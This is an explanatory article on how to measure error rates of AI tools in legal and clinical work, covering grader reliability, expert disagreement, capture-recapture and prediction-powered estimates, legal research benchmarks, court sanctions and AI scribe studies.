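Checking is most accurate when somebody has already written down the right answer. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, built 200 professional tasks at Google DeepMind, including work in law, healthcare and finance. The tasks had an average of 71 criteria each for what the finished work should contain, often with the expected value and how far an answer could differ from it. In a study of 50 tasks, GPT-6 Luna agreed with experts on 96.2% of the criteria, but the remaining 3.8% is still large compared with an error rate of 1%. An expert had also spent three to eight hours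 preparing each task, which nobody does for a lawyer's everyday questions.

A grader can also notice an error and have nowhere to record it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model grader noted suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed nearly all the notes about lost or unconfirmed orders under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the grader's scores. No formula can correct a rate of zero from a gate like this, because it would report zero whatever the true rate was. A legal grader whose form has a box for false citations but none for omissions could have the same problem.

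### When the experts disagree

In the MKA study, experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of the criteria. Experts agree much less when the right answer isn't written down. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones. The paper also cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities.

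Lawyers also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three annotators with legal training reached an alpha of 0.615 on 500 legal questions in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and the legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reached 0.651 when they judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. In *LEXam* (2025), three experts gave 50 law exam answers marks out of 10, and their marks differed by about two points on average.

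Some of this disagreement is about questions that have no single right answer. A statute usually sets the length of a limitation period, but suppose the lawyer's client has an email in which the customer promised to "look into the balance". Whether that counts as a written acknowledgement of the debt may depend on how a judge reads it, and perhaps no court in the jurisdiction has ruled on similar words. A clinician deciding whether to give a blood thinner to an 84-year-old who often falls has to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, and two careful doctors can weigh them differently. If a model picks one answer, a grader who prefers the other may count it as an error.

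Clearer questions can reduce some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, though. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split legal answers into separate points before lawyers graded them, which improved their agreement on correctness by 11%, but they still agreed little about relevance.

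The choice of expert can change the measured error rate. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often each physician passes a reply. Swapping one physician for another could easily change a measured failure rate by more than the error rate of a good tool. A firm could report how many answers all its reviewers marked wrong and how many only some marked wrong, which would at least separate clear mistakes from disputes.

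### Errors that nobody notices

A professional's own count includes only the errors she notices, so

experienced rate = true rate × chance of noticing an error

The chance of noticing differs greatly between kinds of error. Suppose 100 of a lawyer's 1,000 memos each contain one serious mistake:

| Mistake | Memos | Chance that the lawyer notices | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented decision | 10 | 90% | 9 |
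| Real decision, wrong holding | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Missing rule or exception | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| All | 100 | 21% | 21 |

These numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is likely to be common. The lawyer notices an error rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 10%, and she notices nearly as many invented decisions as misdescribed ones, although misdescribed ones are four times as common. If an update eliminated invented decisions and changed nothing else, the rate she notices would fall by 43%, to 1.2%, while the true rate would fall by only 10%, to 9%.

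Errors that sound confident and plausible are the most undercounted, because nothing prompts the user to check them. Even experts can miss them at first. Karp and colleagues report that the Polish examiners initially thought the models' judgments were legally valid, and found the faults only on closer reading.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two people who check the same memos separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Say one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 10 must be half of the total, which is then

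12 × 10/6 = 20

Suppose two reviewers independently check the same answers. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so both reviewers missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval for the total number of errors runs from the 16 already found to about 25.

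The method assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first one found than an error the first one missed. This is usually false, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 30 errors, 10 obvious and 20 subtle. The first reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 15% of the subtle ones, and the second catches 60% and 20%. On average they find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, as before. The estimate is still 20, but the reviewers have missed 14 errors instead of four.

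If both lawyers learned the same outdated limitation period, neither will flag it and the estimate won't include it. But if one lawyer concentrates on citations and the other on dates, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

A model may also not be a reliable second reviewer, because the graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's study often repeated one another's mistakes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a more sophisticated way to combine several imperfect graders that accounts for some items being harder than others. The method still requires the graders' remaining errors to be independent, and the paper recommends using human-checked answers where that is doubtful and people can provide them.

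### Incident counts without a denominator

Lists of court cases with invented citations show that lawyers have filed false material and that some of it was caught. They can't show how often a model invents a citation, because the number of recorded cases is

incidents = uses × error rate × share that lawyers miss × share that others catch and record

If a list contains 1,000 cases involving invented citations and lawyers used models for a million filings, 1 filing in 1,000 led to a recorded incident. If they used models for 100 million filings, the rate was 1 in 100,000. Nobody can calculate the rate without knowing the number of filings. Even then, it would cover only recorded incidents and leave out invented citations that lawyers removed or courts overlooked.

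Trends are just as ambiguous. If the number of invented citations caught in court filings doubles in a year, models may be inventing twice as many per filing, the error rate may have halved while use quadrupled, or judges may have started checking more citations.

### Combining human and automatic grading

None of this makes measurement hopeless. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a human-checked sample to correct a program's grades without estimating its sensitivity or specificity:

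estimate = program's rate on the large set + (human rate − program's rate on the sample)

Suppose the program flags 20.5% of 10,000 memos as containing an error. Lawyers and the program both grade another 500, chosen at random from the same work. The lawyers find errors in 99 of them (19.8%) and the program flags 104 (20.8%). The program's rate is one point too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 19.5%.

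If the program missed 10 of the 99 errors the lawyers found and raised 15 false alarms, the combined estimate has a margin of error of ±2.1 points. The lawyers' 500 grades alone would give ±3.5 points, and they would have to check about 1,370 memos to match the combined estimate. The program doesn't have to be especially accurate to save the lawyers much of this work.

The saving can disappear when errors are rare. For the tool that is wrong on 1% of claims, the grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity adds so many false alarms that the basic method is less precise than human grading alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the program's grades less weight when they are unreliable. With the best weighting, each human check in this example is worth about 1.25 checks made without the program. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader is right no more often than the model it grades,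 no unbiased correction that treats the grader as a black box can make human checks worth more than twice as much. For a tool that is right 99% of the time, the saving can therefore be large only if the grader is right more than 99% of the time.

The firm can do better by having lawyers check all 387 claims the program flagged in the original 10,000, which would separate the 90 real errors from the false alarms. They would then check a random 1,000 of the 9,613 claims the program passed. If they found no errors, the error rate among passed claims would be below 0.3% by the rule of three, so the overall rate would be between 0.9% and about 1.2%. If they found one, the upper end would be about 1.4%. Checking 1,387 claims chosen at random from all 10,000 would instead give a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

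All these methods treat the human grades as correct. If the lawyers notice only a quarter of the misdescribed decisions, the corrected rate will omit the other three-quarters. The lawyers therefore have to open every cited decision and look for missing rules. This is much slower than an ordinary review, but it may be practical for 1,387 claims even though it would not be for 10,000.

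## Legal work: advertised accuracy and independent tests

Companies that sell legal research software used to tell lawyers that their products did not hallucinate. In 2024 researchers found false statements or unsupported citations in 17% to 33% of the answers from three of those products. The products have changed since then, and there are few independent figures for the current versions.

### "Hallucination-free" citations

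LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both launched research tools that search a database before answering, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a 2026 survey of archived web pages, documents how the companies advertised these tools. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, but it also advised lawyers in the same article to check the sources.

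LexisNexis's promise covered only the links. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool linked to a real case, but a different judge had decided it, so the answer was wrong even though the link was genuine.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three products and GPT-4 on 202 legal queries. They registered the queries publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions they already knew the products would fail. Eighty of the queries were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

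They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. An answer was incomplete if the product declined to answer, didn't address the question or gave no citation for its key claims. But an accurate answer to only part of the question still counted as correct, so a memo that left out the written acknowledgement of the debt could have passed.

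| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 47–50% |

Ask Practical Law AI seems about as safe as Lexis+ AI only when incomplete answers are counted. It searched only Thomson Reuters's own practice articles, so it often could not answer. GPT-4, working without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal products. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

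Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which left more room for mistakes in Westlaw's. If errors were spread evenly and independently over the words, Westlaw's error rate at Lexis+ AI's length would have been about 22% instead of 33%. This rough calculation suggests that length could explain more than half of the gap between the two tools, though lawyers would still have to check the longer answers.

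The products also tended to fail in different ways. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while 61% of Westlaw's involved a reasoning error, often about a relevant document the search had found. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court has no power to do. In several others, it gave the opposite of what a court had held. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described a similar problem with both companies' tools. They might answer a question about Missouri's insanity defence sensibly but misdescribe a real case they cited.

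The researchers had to paste each query into the products' websites by hand. Thomson Reuters sold the Westlaw tool to law firms but had not made it generally available for research, and the researchers tested it only in late May 2024, a month after finishing the others.

Both companies disputed the findings. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its internal testing had shown a lower hallucination rate. That may well be true, since an internal test could have used easier or more typical questions, but an unpublished figure is little help to a lawyer. By then, LexisNexis had also released a second generation of its tool, which the study did not cover.

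A better objection is that the queries were deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues accept this and say that they were testing the companies' claim that RAG had solved hallucination, not estimating how often the products hallucinate in ordinary use. The 202 queries were enough to show that RAG had not solved it, but too few to give a precise rate even for hard questions. The 95% confidence interval for Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate runs from about 12% to 23%.

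### Quieter advertising

After the study, most vendors toned down their claims. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 blog post about its linked legal citations, although LLRX found the original wording still online in the Australian version. Thomson Reuters began to write about reducing or minimising hallucinations and told users to verify everything. CourtAid, a small vendor, left up a 2023 post in which it claimed to eliminate the potential for hallucination. LLRX found little evidence that Harvey had ever made such a promise, and Harvey published a benchmark on hallucinations in 2024.

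Some lawyers believed the earlier claims. One told a US court that they had relied on Lexis+ AI because of its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy", and was fined $3,500. Another said that Eve, a legal AI company, had given assurances about its safeguards in training sessions. Promises made in person don't appear on archived web pages, so a survey of websites probably understates how much vendors promised.

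LLRX also argues that it is "foolish" to use the Stanford figures against vendors in 2026, because the tools are now much better. That is a good reason not to quote 33% as the error rate of today's Westlaw, but LLRX gives no newer rate. For general models, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is now old too, and a general chatbot's rate is weak evidence about a product with a legal database.

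### AI products against lawyers

In 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared legal AI products with lawyers. Its first study, in February, covered tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Thomson Reuters advertises that its CoCounsel product scored between 73.2% and 89.6% on four of these tasks, more than ten points above the lawyers on each. *VLAIR* (2025), which Vals AI published in October, covered legal research, which the first study had not.

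For this second study, law firms wrote 200 questions about US law, along with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI, answered the same questions. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Legal Tech Monitor pointed out that the results do not include any of the three largest legal research platforms.

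The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71%. Overall scores, which also included citations and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the products and 69% for the lawyers. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products but scored about six points lower on citations.

These percentages are easy to misread as shares of correct answers. The graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points for accuracy:

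| Points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Correct, with at most minor omissions |
| 2 | Right conclusion, with minor errors or omissions |
| 1 | Right conclusion, but with errors or omissions serious enough to make the answer unreliable |
| 0 | Wrong, or no answer |

A score of 80% is an average of 2.4 points. A product could get that score by answering 80% of questions fully right and 20% completely wrong, or by reaching the right conclusion every time but making minor errors in 60% of its answers. The lawyer with the limitation memo would much prefer the second product, but she can't tell from the score which one she has.

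The comparison with the lawyers is also less clear than it looks. Vals AI reports that the AI products did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9. That would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but the published scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the products. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because their answers were shorter and left out points in the reference answers.

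Still, the study is good evidence that these products could match lawyers working without AI on single, self-contained research questions. Their scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not drop. Vals AI disclosed that at least one of the participants was its customer.

Alexi soon advertised its scores in a Business Wire press release, claiming that it was "8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law". But the graders had scored how relevant and strong the citations were on a scale of 0 to 3, so an 8% higher score does not mean that Alexi was 8% more likely to cite valid law.

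### Tests published in 2026

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the law of all 50 states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from tables that US Department of Labor attorneys compile every year. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build.

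| Tool | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. If a lawyer asked which states had a certain rule, Westlaw's tool would give her a long list in which half the states were wrong, while Lexis+ AI would give her a short list that left out most of the states with the rule. She could correct the Westlaw list by reading the statute of each state on it, but to correct the Lexis+ AI list she would have to search the law of every state not on it.

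The researchers had an interest in STARA doing well, and they treated it more generously in one respect. They checked the 181 cases where STARA seemed to have found a rule that didn't exist, and found that 135 of the rules were real and the government attorneys had missed them. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, which would have taken far more work. The lack of a full correction can't explain Westlaw's low score, because even if its tool had found all 135 of those rules, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66%.

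The way a lawyer asks a question also affects the answer. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. Lexis+ AI accepted much longer questions, but half of its answers to 24 questions changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026, has more than 1,200 tasks modelled on law firm work. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that leading general models completed fewer than 10% of them when missing one criterion meant failing the whole task. The benchmark has about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task, so a model that met 96% of them would complete only about 10% of the tasks if failures were independent. The result covers general models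 from last spring, not Harvey's own product.

In its latest legal evaluation, Vals AI tested 23 general models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems, rather than updating its research study. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a July review, found that legal AI tools change quickly, while evaluations of them appear slowly and measure different tasks. A lawyer therefore can't use the results from 2024, 2025 and 2026 to work out how fast the error rate is falling.

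### Court decisions involving invented material

In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since tried to list every similar decision worldwide in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation but sometimes a false quotation or a misdescribed case. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

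The database had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. *Commit or Abstain?*, also from October, gives a count of 2,203 for what is presumably the same database, including 1,264 cases from 2026.

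These counts can't give an error rate without the number of filings, and they are even less informative about specialist products. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Afane and colleagues add that the incidents reported by the time of their study came largely from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms. This could be because the specialist products are safer, because their users check more carefully, or because fewer people file documents with them.

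### *United States v. Farris*

Some of the cases involve specialist products. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe was appealing a client's sentence for drug offences. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file name of his main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Howe admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and prepared the reply brief the same way. He said he was not familiar with the program and accepted that he had failed to verify what it wrote.

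Every authority that the court questioned was real. But three quotations in the main brief did not appear in the sources it cited, and the judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority. The brief also misdescribed two earlier decisions. It said the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase for a leadership role, when the court had upheld it. It also said there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had supervised anyone, when he had conceded that he did. The court had set aside the increase in that case only because of how the lower court had counted the participants.

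Looking up the case names would have caught none of this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for testing whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges cited the Stanford study as a warning that even tools from trusted providers can be inaccurate. The study had not tested CoCounsel, but this case is evidence about that product.

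### One product in one area of law

Suppose the lawyer with the limitation memo is considering using CoCounsel to research limitation periods in her own state. *Farris* gives her good reason to open every decision CoCounsel cites and to search for every quotation. But it doesn't show whether CoCounsel is better or worse than a competitor, and neither do the research tests above, which didn't include CoCounsel.

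Even if a test did include her product, she might learn little from it about how the product handles limitation periods. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) notes that hallucination can vary substantially with the type of legal question. If five of 200 test questions concerned limitation periods and the product got all five right, its error rate on such questions could still be as high as 45%. She also cannot assume that a tool that does badly on unemployment law in 50 states will do badly on one limitation statute.

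The old figures are still useful for deciding whether to check. If her product hallucinates only a tenth as often as Lexis+ AI did in 2024, and only one hallucinated answer in ten has the wrong filing date, about 1 date in 590 would be wrong. That is still above the error rate of 1 in 750 at which her check becomes worthwhile. These assumptions are guesses, but she would need considerably better ones to justify skipping the check, and a test the size of Stanford's is too small to provide them.

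## Clinical work: advertised accuracy and independent tests

Legal vendors promised citations free of hallucinations, while Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells clinical software, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. Tests of other clinical tools have found far higher rates of serious error, although the results depend heavily on the grader's standard. Doctors also make mistakes, and in a randomised study they planned treatment better when they could use a language model.

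### The Pieces settlement

Pieces' software summarises hospital patients' care and drafts progress notes inside their electronic records. By September 2024 it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate, for "severe" ones.

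Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals that used the software, including at least four major ones in Texas. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims*, 2024), but the September 2024 settlement imposed none. Pieces agreed to define any such metric it advertised and explain how it had calculated it. It could instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). It also has to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

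Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The settlement did not establish who was right, and the attorney general's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. The agreement runs until September 2029, though Pieces could ask to end it after the first year.

### What would support 1 in 100,000

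A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that a second AI screens a random sample of the company's summaries for possible severe hallucinations, and a physician reviews the ones it flags. This saves physicians a lot of time, but they never see the errors that the second AI misses. If it catches only half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate will be half the true rate.

If Pieces could show that its screening works, physicians wouldn't have to read all of the roughly 300,000 clean summaries that the rule of three requires. If it planted severe errors in 100 summaries and the second AI flagged every one, the AI's sensitivity would probably be above 97%. The AI could then screen about 310,000 random summaries, and if physicians found no severe errors among those it flagged, the result would roughly support the advertised rate. If the AI flagged 3% of the good summaries, physicians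 would have to read about 9,300, which is a lot but feasible for a company with 5.4 million summaries.

The main weakness is that the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. The second AI might also miss the same kinds of errors as the first, as the graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's study often did.

A hospital would also need to know whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, 5.4 million summaries would include 54 that do. If the rate is instead 1 in 100,000 statements and each summary has 20 statements, there could be 1,080 severe hallucinations. Neither number would include omissions, such as a missing allergy.

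### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to correct and sign. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used one for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts, usually on the same day. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reported these results:

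| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts where it posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information misattributed or included by accident | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 32% | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Serious hallucinations occurred at 2,500 times the rate Pieces advertised. The two products do different jobs and may define "serious" differently, but the definitions would have to differ enormously to explain a gap that large.

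The 18% figure is probably too low, because the physicians had to judge omissions from memory. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can spot a false statement by reading the note, but has to remember what the patient said to notice an omission.

Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, went into the record unedited with a serious error. The number would be lower if physicians were more likely to leave good drafts unedited, but serious errors may also have remained in notes that physicians did edit.

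Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight simulated British consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with transcripts, which makes omissions easier to find. Four doctors rated the severity of each error. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Only 5.3% of omissions were severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the severe errors, all of which a hospital would have missed if it counted only false statements.

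### One set of notes, two error rates

Those two studies used products from 2024 and early 2025. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes last summer on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. It and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements.

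At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes, ranging from 21% to 42% across the three products. Two scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In another case, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some errors, but the rate was still 24.8% when invented identities and dates were not counted.

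Fox and colleagues then measured how much the result depended on their instructions to the grader, Claude Opus 5. When they told it to reject any alleged error that it could defensibly reject, it found errors in 27.8% of 115 sampled notes. When they told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 96.5% of the same notes.

The true figure is probably higher than the strict one. One physician upheld 20 of 21 errors that had survived the strict review, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the two also accepted all 13 errors they saw that the review had rejected, which were drawn from those the models had rated important. The clinicians accepted nearly everything they were shown, so they may have been inclined to agree.

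The grader's standard also makes it hard to tell whether scribes have improved. Omissions were only 23% of the errors in this study, compared with 84% in Draper and colleagues', but Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis two years earlier. The strict instruction excluded many omissions from the count because a grader can usually argue that a missing detail didn't matter.

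### Notes written by people

Several research teams have compared the quality of AI-written and human-written clinical documents. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* counted errors in ward-round records for poisoned patients. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital judged 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was AI-generated.

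The Veterans Health Administration compared notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians for five standard primary care visits (UW Medicine, 2026). The clinicians' notes were better for all five, and epocrates reports that the gap was widest for a visit about back pain with background noise.

| Document and measure | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes: share with a hallucination | 31% | 20% |
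| Ward-round records: errors per record (GPT-5.1) | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Ward-round records: omissions per record | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Ward-round records: fabrications per record | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Discharge summaries: share that both reviewers trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Back pain visit: quality score out of 50 | 20.3 | 43.8 |

The AI documents did worse overall, mainly because they left things out. GPT-5.1 made 0.93 more errors per ward-round record than the physicians did, and 0.77 of these were omissions. The difference in fabrications was too small to be meaningful. The Dutch clinicians similarly rated the AI summaries less complete, about equally correct and more concise.

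These results are a poor guide to the risk in a signed note, because a clinician normally edits the AI's draft before signing it. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe would want to compare edited drafts with notes that clinicians wrote unaided.

### Potentially harmful advice

A model that advises on treatment can cause harm even if every sentence in its reply is true. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models of the GPT-4o generation gave unsafe answers to 5–13% of 222 patient questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested advice to doctors instead, and their results include models from 2026.

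They started from 100 requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered to protect patients' privacy. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice. Three physicians independently rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model's reply contained a severe error if it recommended a seriously harmful action or left out an essential one, provided all three physicians had given that action the most extreme rating. An automatic grader compared the replies with these ratings and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

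Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four clinical products that search medical sources. The share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical products had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which led to potential severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice.

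The grader was strict about omissions and often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

The effective sample is also smaller than the 1,100 cases tested. That count includes the variants, and results within each group of 11 had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The design effect is therefore between 6 and 9.5, which makes the test about as precise as one with 116 to 183 unrelated cases. At that size, a rate of 2.9% has a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

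### What a HealthBench score of 65 means

OpenAI's main test of medical advice for clinicians is HealthBench Professional. The GPT-6 Astra system card, as corrected on September 22, gives Astra a score of 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5. These scores do not measure how often answers are wrong, so Astra's score does not mean that about 35% of its answers are wrong.

In the original HealthBench, a reply earns points for the criteria that the grader marks as met, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains. Suppose a clinician asks about a blood thinner and there are four criteria:

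| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Says to check kidney function | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Says when to repeat blood tests | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 20 | 65% | 65% |

These replies are invented. The first is incomplete but contains nothing false, while the second gives the wrong dose. A rubric can give these two replies different scores by deducting points for dangerous statements, but an average over many replies would still combine missing details with serious mistakes.

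Astra's scores on the other versions of the test also show why subtracting from 100 doesn't give an error rate. It scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, 58.3 on the original HealthBench and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. Subtracting would give error rates of 4.5%, 41.7% and 63.4%, but those numbers mostly reflect which questions and criteria OpenAI included.

The scores include an adjustment for length, because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment is

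(3,185 − 2,000)/500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points

This lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote replies of about the same length and lost 3.6 points, so length explains almost none of the difference between them. Astra probably does give better answers on this test, but a clinician can't tell from a 4.2-point gain how many wrong doses she would avoid by using it.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

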